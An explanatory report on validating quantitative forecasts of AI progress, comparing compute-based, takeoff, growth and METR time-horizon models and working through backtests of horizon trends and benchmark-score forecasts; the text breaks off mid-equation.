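# Validating and Backtesting Quantitative Models of AI Progress

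## What do quantitative models of AI progress predict, and which parts can be checked?

Quantitative models of AI progress use measured trends to predict when AI will reach future capabilities. These may be trends in the computing power used to train AI systems, the efficiency of their algorithms, scores on tests of ability, or the size of the world economy. The models usually predict when some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, loosely a system that can do almost all the cognitive work people do. Such models now shape expectations in research, industry and government, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy institute RAND. The review also found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested two of the most influential models, Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's.

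A model that gives a forecast for 2045 also implies predictions for this year and the next few. Researchers can check those without waiting until 2045, when the forecast itself can be scored.

### Four families of model

The simplest models extend a single measured trend. A much-used example is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional would need, that an AI system completes on its own with a stated probability, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. If the horizon is h today and keeps doubling every D months, it will be h × 2^(t/D) after t months. At the seven-month rate, AI agents would handle week-long projects by the late 2020s. This method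 extrapolates the trend without modelling why the horizon grows.

Compute-requirement models start from a different question: how much computation would it take to train a system of a given ability, and when could a developer afford it? Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the human brain as her reference point. TAI is transformative AI, whose effect on the world would at least match that of the Industrial Revolution. For the hypotheses to which she gave most weight, she calculated

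training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶. P is the number of adjustable parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α describe how the need for training data rises with P. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse (it is unrelated to METR's time horizon). Cotra thought any value of H from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Raising H from the bottom of that range to the top raises the median requirement from about 10³¹ FLOP to about 10³⁸.

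Her other hypotheses give an even wider range of estimates. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the median is about 10²⁸ FLOP if the reference is what one brain computes between birth and the age of 32, and about 10⁴¹ FLOP if it is everything that nervous systems computed over evolution. The affordability half of the calculation is better supported. Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

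Takeoff models add feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a small part of research or the economy to automating nearly all of it, or to exceeding human level. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. Davidson's unit is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, as better methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. One FLOP with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute,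 though he found anything from one to eight plausible. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents 10,000 samples of the parameter values in Davidson's model. His median takeoff length was about three years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) combines this feedback with METR's trend. It extrapolates the time horizon against effective compute, up to the level at which an AI, called an Automated Coder, could replace a project's entire coding staff. It then simulates the AI's "research taste", its skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, up to superintelligence. In December 2025, after adjusting the model's output by judgement, Lifland put his median arrival date for the Automated Coder in mid-2032 and Kokotajlo put his in 2030.

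Long-run growth models extrapolate from economic history. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) does this with gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. The doubling time of that output has shrunk over the long run, with interruptions, a pattern called superexponential growth. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson used Roodman's data to calculate a doubling time of 223 years around 1820, 83 years around 1870 and 15 years around 1977. A curve that continued this pattern would reach explosive growth at a definite date. However, the doubling time was longer than in 1977 at the most recent dates, at 23 years around 2000 and 19 years around 2019.

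Models of AI progress predict different events, such as an Automated Coder, transformative AI, the automation of all cognitive work, or explosive growth, so two models with different dates do not necessarily disagree.

### Inputs, intermediate outputs and final outputs

Each of these models has inputs we can observe now, intermediate outputs we can observe within a few years, and a final output that may be decades away.

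| Model | Inputs observable now | Intermediate outputs | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | Time horizons of released systems | Horizons of the next few years' systems | Date when the horizon reaches a chosen length |
| Cotra | Price of compute, algorithmic efficiency, spending | Size of the largest affordable training run | Date of transformative AI |
| Davidson | The same, plus investment in research | Share of tasks AI could automate, AI's addition to world output | Length of takeoff, date of full automation |
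| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Time horizons, compute and staff of the leading project | Later horizons, speed-up of coding by AI | Dates of the Automated Coder and superintelligence |
| Roodman | World output to date | World growth over the coming years | Date of explosive growth |

The entries in the intermediate column are harder to check than they look, though some come with a usable test. Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence for longer ones. He would also rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding than time horizons, if reliable measurements existed. Davidson's main capability measure, the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform, is harder to use. He conceded that it can't be measured straightforwardly today, and he reported GDP measures alongside it. Statistical offices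 publish GDP, but it lags behind capabilities, and a shortage of physical capital could hold it down even as AI improved.

The amount of compute, or the length of horizon, that the final event requires is a parameter that fits none of the columns. It is an input to the calculation, but nobody can measure it before the event. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced her work, Cotra warned that many of her parameters "aren't pinned down well". Kokotajlo and colleagues say that only some of theirs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

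### A toy threshold model

A one-line model shows how much this matters:

years to threshold = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ growth in orders of magnitude per year

Davidson used this version before turning to the full simulation. With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude and growth of 0.5 a year, takeoff lasts 8 years. The 0.5 is an average because he expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by about 0.4 once developers could no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips used in a single run.

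The divisor is the sum of three growth rates on a logarithmic scale, because effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent. Cotra assumes that after 2025, algorithmic efficiency and computation per dollar each double every 2.5 years, which adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year for each. Spending doubles every two years under her assumptions, which adds 0.15 and brings the total to 0.39. Analysts can compare each of the three rates with records.

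If the growth rate is between 0.4 and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and the gap is anywhere in Davidson's range of 1 to 8 orders of magnitude, closing the gap takes between 1.4 years (1 ÷ 0.7) and 20 years (8 ÷ 0.4). Even if several years of careful measurement fixed the growth rate at exactly 0.5, the range would still be 2 to 16 years. Observing the growth rate doesn't test the size of the gap, which is the source of most of the uncertainty. The gap varies by a factor of eight, while the growth rate varies by a factor of less than two. The same is true of Cotra's compute requirement. Her medians for short and long effective horizons, about 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP in Epoch AI's summary, are five orders of magnitude apart. At 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, that is a difference of nearly thirteen years, even before her ceilings on spending and price improvements slow growth.

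For METR's trend, the gap is the number of times today's horizon must double to reach the one that full automation of coding requires. Kokotajlo was unsure whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be a hundred years. A hundred years is 1,200 months, so the longer requirement adds about ten doublings. These would take six years at seven months each, or 3.4 years at the four-month pace he saw in recent data.

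The passage of time can rule out small values of the gap, but not large ones. If effective compute has grown by 1.5 orders of magnitude since the starting point and AI has not yet reached the threshold, the gap must be larger than 1.5, but it could still be anything up to 8. In Cotra's report, for example, the lifetime hypothesis, taken at face value, implied a substantial probability that the compute used for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, would already be enough for transformative AI. It was not, which counted against the low end of her range. Even this limited check is difficult in Davidson's model, because an observer would first have to establish when AI passed the 20% mark.

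The growth rate used as the divisor also changes over time. In Davidson's full simulation with best-guess inputs, human investment alone would take about 12 years to close the gap, and adding automation cuts that to about 5. Growth measured before AI does much of the research therefore tests the slow part of the path. Kokotajlo's results also depend on the shape of the curve. With other parameters unchanged, his version of the model reaches the Automated Coder in 2029 if the horizon trend is superexponential and in 2034 if it is exponential.

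New data on observed inputs can still change a forecast substantially. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that compute and algorithms have grown faster than Davidson expected, and that with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040. His estimate of the gap remains as uncertain as before. Changes to a model's structure can matter more than new data. Kokotajlo and colleagues' own model predicts superhuman coding about five years later than its April 2025 predecessor did, and they attribute only 0.6 of those years to slower growth in measured horizons. Most of the rest came from changes in how they modelled the research process.

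### Fitting and testing

Analysts fit a model by choosing parameters that make it match known data, and test it by comparing its predictions with data they didn't use to fit it. A close fit is weak evidence by itself, because an analyst who can choose a curve's shape can usually find one that passes near the points.

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past data that the analyst withheld when fitting it. For METR's trend, an analyst could fit the doubling time on systems released up to 2023, extend the line, and compare it with the time horizons of systems from 2024 and 2025. This would test an intermediate output, as would scoring old forecasts of benchmark results or checking the dated milestones of a published scenario.

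Models with many components allow two more demanding tests. In a hindcast, the analyst starts the model at an earlier date and runs it forward to dates whose outcomes are known. For example, Davidson's simulation could start from 2015 conditions and produce compute and algorithmic efficiency for 2025. In a backcast, the analyst runs the model backward from its start date and checks whether it reproduces the recorded past. Both can test inputs and intermediate outputs together, and both can reveal that a model's account of the present conflicts with its own equations. Comparing assumed with actual growth in compute and algorithms tests only the inputs. Inputs are also all that can be tested with historical data on how research effort turns into progress, which are evidence about the strength of the feedback in takeoff models.

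Most tests on past data are pseudo-out-of-sample, meaning the person running them already knows the outcome. Hindsight may have shaped the choice of benchmark, starting year or curve. Someone who backtests the time horizon today chose that measure after seeing how smoothly it rose. Forecasts published before the event avoid this problem, but they are fewer and cover short spans.

Growth models are unusual because their final prediction is a future value of the same series that supplies their data. A hindcast from 1900 can therefore test the growth equation directly against world output, but only at growth rates far below the explosive ones the equation implies for the future.

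## How is a trend extrapolation tested on data it has not seen?

A trend extrapolation is the simplest of these models to backtest, but a single backtest can mislead. A series may contain outliers or sudden shifts in level, and these alone can make a poor method beat a better one (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). The usual remedy is a rolling-origin test, which repeats the backtest from successive past dates.

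### The rolling-origin procedure

The statistician Rob Hyndman, who wrote the textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* with George Athanasopoulos, has a version for forecasts several steps ahead, which the software company SAS (2016) describes on its blog. In outline, the analyst works as follows:

1. Choose an origin, a past date that stands in for the present.
2. Fit the method using only data from before the origin.
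3. Forecast several distances ahead, such as three months, six months and a year.
4. Record the error of each forecast.
5. Move the origin forward, usually by one observation, and repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Average the errors separately for each distance.

The last step matters because a method can be accurate at three months and useless at three years.

The analyst also has to decide how much of the past to use. An expanding window starts every fit at the beginning of the series, while a sliding window covers a fixed length of time and drops old data as it moves. *5.2 Cross-Validation*, from an online text on forecasting fish catches, illustrates both with anchovy landings. The expanding version fits 1964–1973 to forecast 1974, then 1964–1974 to forecast 1975, and so on up to 1989, which gives 16 forecasts. The sliding version always fits the latest ten years. An expanding window gives steadier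 estimates if the trend is stable, but a sliding one adapts faster if the trend has changed. In *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, Tashman (2000) found that researchers had not formally analysed such choices and argued that this made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare.

Ordinary cross-validation, in which the analyst hides random parts of the data, is less suitable here because it would let a forecast for 2024 draw on data from 2025. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2022) show that it can still be valid for some machine-learning forecasts, but many practitioners avoid it for time series because successive observations are correlated and the process generating them may change.

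An average error means little until the analyst compares it with the error of a forecast that takes no skill. One benchmark is the no-change forecast, which assumes the quantity will stay at its latest value. Another is the drift forecast, which extends a straight line from the first observation through the latest. A more elaborate method is useful only if its average error is lower than that of both benchmarks.

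### Errors, coverage and independence

Time horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so errors in minutes would give nearly all the weight to the newest systems. A log scale avoids this:

error in doublings = log₂(observed ÷ predicted)

An error of +1 means the observed horizon was twice the prediction, and −1 means it was half. Multiplying the error by the line's doubling time converts it to calendar time. If the line doubles every 174 days, an error of +0.5 means the horizon arrived 87 days earlier than predicted.

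The log scale treats each doubling of task length as an equal step, which is doubtful for METR's tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems and compared this with the time the task takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

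Forecasters often state intervals as well as single values. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, and for well-calibrated 80% intervals it should approach 80% over many forecasts. Checking this takes many outcomes. Four independent outcomes would all fall inside well-calibrated 80% intervals 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so a perfect record over four is little evidence for or against calibration. Very wide intervals also achieve high coverage, so the analyst has to report their width too.

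An interval for the growth rate reflects only how well past data determine the slope of the trend line. An interval for the next observation must also allow for scatter around the line and for a change in the trend itself.

Rolling-origin tests produce many more forecasts than independent pieces of evidence. Suppose an analyst has twelve AI systems, starts forecasting after the third, and forecasts every later system at each origin. This yields 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 forecasts but only nine outcomes to compare them with, and the twelfth system alone appears in nine of the errors. The nine outcomes aren't independent either. If developers all adopt a better training method in one year, every later system will be above a line fitted before that year.

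Adding a second success rate helps less than it seems to, because METR estimates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted two-parameter curve. The 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent estimate, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on the measure's limitations.

SAS's summary of Hyndman's advice suggests holding back about 20% of the history for testing, and always a period at least as long as the forecast. METR's series runs from GPT-2 in February 2019 to a system released in April 2026. To test a five-year forecast on it, an analyst would have to fit the line on about two years of data.

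### METR's horizons as a worked example

In January, METR (2026) published 50% horizons measured on an enlarged set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025. It therefore doubled 4.1 times in 713 days, or once every 174 days.

GPT-5 came out 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending the line to that date gives 60 × 2^(164/174), or about 115 minutes, and METR measured 214. Claude Opus 4.5 came out another 109 days later. The line gives 178 minutes for it, and METR measured 320. The errors are +0.89 and +0.85 doublings, so both systems reached their horizons about five months earlier than the line predicted.

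A line through two points depends heavily on both, so the next table repeats the exercise with a regression of log horizon on release date, from four origins. It uses the systems in METR's announcement that set a record when they came out: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o (at a rounded 5 minutes), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. o1-preview, which came out between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is left out because the announcement gives no new value for it. Predictions are in minutes.

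| Latest system in the fit | Doubling time | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 860 days | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 176 days | | 41 | 64 | 98 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 144 days | | | 118 | 200 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 133 days | | | | 265 |
| Observed | | 60 | 121 | 214 | 320 |

All ten predictions are too low. The May 2024 fit fails badly because it is based on three versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal horizons. The February 2025 regression has almost the same slope as the two-point line but predicts less accurately, because a regression line doesn't have to pass through the latest observation. Its fitted horizon for that observation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is only 34 minutes.

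Leaving out the May 2024 origin, whose forecasts all reach more than nine months ahead, six forecasts remain. Their average errors, ignoring sign, can be set against those of the two simple benchmarks:

| Method | Error under 4 months ahead | Error 5 to 9 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8 doublings | 1.9 doublings |
| Drift, from GPT-4 through the latest system | 0.3 doublings | 0.6 doublings |
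| Regression | 0.9 doublings | 1.4 doublings |

At short distances, the regression was slightly worse than assuming no progress. The drift forecast did best, and from the April 2025 origin it came within 6% of both later horizons. But each figure averages only three forecasts, and the six forecasts predict only three different outcomes.

The choice of window matters just as much. For the Claude Opus 4.5 forecast from the August 2025 origin, the longest window, which also includes GPT-2 (2 seconds in 2019), gives a doubling time of 196 days and a prediction of 128 minutes, too low by a factor of 2.5. The shortest, a sliding window of the latest three systems, gives 95 days and 504 minutes, too high by a factor of 1.6. The prediction from the fit to data from 2023 onwards fell between the two.

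Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran a similar test with more of METR's data in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will build their own software. They fitted a line to frontier systems released in 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the eight frontier systems that followed. All eight were above the line, and the median ratio of observed to predicted horizon was 3.6, or 1.8 doublings. This result is better treated as one clear miss than as eight separate ones, because a single change of pace would have lifted all eight systems. The probability of all eight being above the line would be 1 in 256 if each independently had an even chance.

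Measurement error could explain some of the gap. METR's interval for GPT-5 is 117 to 480 minutes, which just excludes the two-point forecast of 115. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, which just includes the forecast of 178. However, these intervals overstate the uncertainty about growth. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, so an easy or hard selection of tasks moves every system's horizon in the same direction. They are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one horizon. This kind of noise is unlikely to explain why the later systems' horizons were all too high relative to the earlier ones.

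Nguyen and Fithian's result supports the same conclusion. The trend line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers almost all of the range in which making a task longer adds little difficulty. If AI ability had kept improving at a constant rate, METR's time horizon should have grown more slowly after passing 30 minutes. Instead, it doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

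### Did the original uncertainty cover what followed?

In March 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. The current version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, which adds o3, gives 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Later estimates depend on the starting year. METR's January 2026 announcement compares the original 170 tasks with the enlarged set of 228 (doubling times in days, with METR's intervals where it gave them):

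| Systems in the fit | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| From 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The interval covers the new estimate for the whole period, but this is a weak success because the early systems, which METR did not remeasure, strongly influence that slope and can hide a change in the last two years. The recent rate matters more for forecasting, and both recent estimates, 131 and 89 days, are far below the interval's lower end of 166. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the interval implies 132 to 188 minutes by the date of Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 320 minutes.

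Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and did not claim that it would cover such a change. They warned that future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world relevance made up most of their uncertainty. They also reported that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). A month before GPT-5 came out, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the doubling time as seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". At four months per doubling, the forecasts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet become 153 minutes for GPT-5 and 284 for Claude Opus 4.5, which are still too low but much closer to the measured values. METR had not made the faster rate its main forecast, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because only seven frontier systems supported it.

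The choice between these rates strongly affects long-range dates. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Malo and colleagues found a doubling time of 129 days (102 to 154) for systems released since 2023 and projected the same milestone for about September 2027. When they used the series from 2019, they projected November 2028.

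METR's newest time horizon is too uncertain to settle the question. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Malo and colleagues report the value as 17.4 hours. The two-point line gives about 5 hours for April 2026, and the regression through GPT-5 gives about 9. Both forecasts are again too low, but it is unclear by how much, because METR has too few tasks that such a system fails. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Malo and colleagues say that METR no longer actively updates the series, which leaves no comparable horizons for newer systems.

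### Leakage

All of these backtests are pseudo-out-of-sample, which leaves them open to leakage. Leakage occurs when information from after the origin gets into a forecast supposedly made at the origin. It usually makes a method look better than it would have been in use, but it can also make it look worse.

Revised data can leak later information into a test even when the analyst uses only systems released by the forecast origin. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, partly because some had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The 174-day line uses the revised values, which did not exist in February 2025. On the original tasks, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes) give a doubling time of 211 days, with forecasts of 96 minutes for GPT-5 and 137 for Claude Opus 4.5. Their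 measured horizons on those tasks were 138 and 289 minutes. Switching from the revised to the original values therefore reduces the miss for GPT-5 from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4 but increases the miss for Claude Opus 4.5 from 1.8 to 2.1. A strict test would use the data available at the forecast origin and measure later systems on the same tasks.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of method. After seeing the results above, an analyst might adopt the drift forecast and report its small errors as though it had been the obvious choice in 2025, or start the series in 2023 or 2024 because the faster growth is now visible. This can happen without anyone intending it. If many researchers each try one starting date and others copy the most successful, the field has in effect searched through the dates for the best result.

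METR says that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but this comparison did not test the curves on later data. METR (March 2026) also examined other ways of calculating the horizons. Most reasonable variations lowered recent 50% horizons but kept them within their wide intervals, and the selection of tasks mattered more than the analysis. Nguyen and Fithian tested their own curves on withheld data, using five-fold cross-validation, and predicted success on tasks better than METR's method did. Their test shows that the new horizons summarise performance better, but not whether the trend will continue, and their model doesn't use release dates.

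The list of frontier systems depends on hindsight. METR remeasured 14 of 33 systems and left some out because they had been far from the frontier at release. The regression table above is even more selective, since it includes only systems that set a record. Claude Opus 4 is missing because its horizon when it came out in May 2025 was 101 minutes, below o3's 121. The two-point line predicted 85 minutes for its date, a much smaller error than for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster in February 2025 could not know which future systems would set records, and a noisy measurement is more likely to become a record if it is too high. METR's choice of systems adds to the problem, because METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform judgements about risk. It warns readers not to treat the tracker as a complete record of the most capable models.

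Benchmark designers know what current systems can do. Kwa and colleagues note that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests for language models, removed problems that the best models of the time could solve. Because of this filtering, those models score badly. A later system with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would score higher, so a trend line through the first few results will tend to be too steep.

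METR has adapted its tasks to the systems it measures, though it did not filter them this way. It wrote 66 very short tasks to measure systems from before 2023, and in January 2026 it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 as newer systems approached the limit of what the tasks could measure. It had measured human completion times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Kwa and colleagues checked the effect of the short tasks by removing them, fitting the trend to 2023–2025 and extending it back to 2019. They judged that the two trends agreed, though the later one was about 20% faster.

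## How accurate have forecasts of AI benchmark scores been?

METR's time horizon has no upper limit, but most benchmarks record the share of problems a system solves, which cannot exceed 100%. A straight line through such scores soon predicts the impossible. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve instead. They stay near zero while the problems are too hard, rise quickly once systems can solve some of them, and flatten when few unsolved problems remain. Forecasters therefore often fit a sigmoid, which turns any number u into a value between 0 and 1:

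σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u))

Early studies used training compute to predict a system's benchmark scores. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (David Owen, 2024) modelled scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to a summary by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict the aggregate score but not scores on individual tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, 2024) found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores across benchmarks, which suggests that one number can represent a model's general ability. However, an analyst has to test some members of a new model family before placing it on this scale, so the method is of little use for families that don't exist yet.

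### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict the best score at a given date using only information that is public for most models. They compared six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking whose six benchmarks cover instruction following, competition mathematics, science questions, multi-step reasoning and two broad mixtures of tasks.

Each method starts from one input, x, which is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute. Two of the methods go straight to the benchmark score, y:

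y = σ(ax + b)

The other four use a straight line to predict a measure of general capability, z, and then convert it into a score:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Pimpale and colleagues used two versions of z, PC-1 and Elo. PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the answer they prefer from two models. The straight line was fitted only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had outscored or, when x is compute, that no model with less compute had outscored. The second curve was fitted to all the models, because Pimpale and colleagues expected the link between capability and score to be the same for weak and strong ones.

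For the backtest, they sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and ran a rolling-origin test with an expanding window, which gave three origins. They counted errors only for frontier models:

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. A perfect benchmark score is 1, so the best method was off by about 8 percentage points. Release date may predict better than compute in the two-step methods because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute.

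The ranking is based on very few data points. For MMLU-Pro, one of the two broad benchmarks, the three test groups together contain only four models that were at the frontier when they were released. On MuSR, the reasoning benchmark, no model released after January 2024 set a record, so it contributes one test point at most. The 0.013 difference between PC-1 and Elo could easily come from one or two unusual models. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest gives little information about accuracy a year ahead. The method with the lowest of the six errors also probably did better in this backtest than it would on new data.

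Pimpale and colleagues did not compare their methods with a forecast that the latest record would stand, but their published scores allow a rough comparison. On MMLU-Pro, this no-change forecast would have missed the scores of the four later frontier models by 4, 7, 9 and 2 percentage points. It would have done far worse on mathematics, where the record rose from 7% to 38% within one test period. Averaged over benchmarks and test periods, its error is 6 or 7 points, slightly better than the best of the six methods. Pooling all the misses before taking the root mean square raises the error to about 11 points, worse than the best two methods. The backtest therefore doesn't show that the methods beat a no-change forecast over such short periods.

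### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three harder benchmarks for January 2026 by predicting Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo. They used Elo even though PC-1 had done slightly better in the backtest, because many frontier models lacked the scores needed to calculate PC-1. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from Python projects. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench uses open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, where a score of 1 matches the human expert baseline.

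A test of the forecasts can use the same results as the AI 2025 survey, in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the survey's median forecasts and the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
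| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced o3 soon after the survey opened, which is why two of the benchmarks have a second starting score.

The trend model and the survey made almost the same mistakes on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) also gives the SWE-bench result as 81% and calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. The project's own scenario had predicted a higher score. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems held the score down, because separate analyses estimate that only 5 to 10% of the problems contain errors, and 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model in Epoch's own runs.

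The 87% forecast assumed strong elicitation, where developers tune the software around the model to get the best result. For weak elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54%. They based this on their own simple agent, which solved 33% of the problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best published agent using the same model solved 62%. A fair test of the 54% forecast would require running newer models in the same simple agent, so the 80.9% record doesn't show whether that forecast was accurate.

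On RE-Bench, the trend model predicted that AI would match the human experts around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level about a year earlier, although its score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. The 95% interval for the date ran from August 2025 to May 2033. It contained the outcome, but an interval of nearly eight years is a weak test of the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out inference scaling, in which a model does more computation before it answers.

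Errors measured in percentage points look larger in the middle of the range than near the ends, because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. Converting each score p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), undoes the sigmoid. On that scale, the survey's 7-point overshoot on SWE-bench Verified (0.55) is about as large as its 13-point undershoot on OSWorld (0.57), and the 20-point miss on Cybench (1.03) is nearly twice as large.

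The survey's accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the final result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median of 40% combined forecasts from people who expected too little with forecasts from people who reacted slightly too strongly to the announcement.

Fewer than half of the respondents gave the optional 80% intervals. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%, with a range from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. There were hundreds of intervals, but they all predicted the same five results, so they are limited evidence of how well calibrated the respondents are. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this later.

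Forecasts of revenue were much worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals included the outcome. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2024 is about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the corrected figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about half of the error on a log scale, and the rest came from underestimating growth, which was by a factor of about 4.8.

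### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A benchmark near its ceiling can't show much further progress, and one that no system can solve shows none at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α a measure of how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, then

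score = σ(α(C − D))

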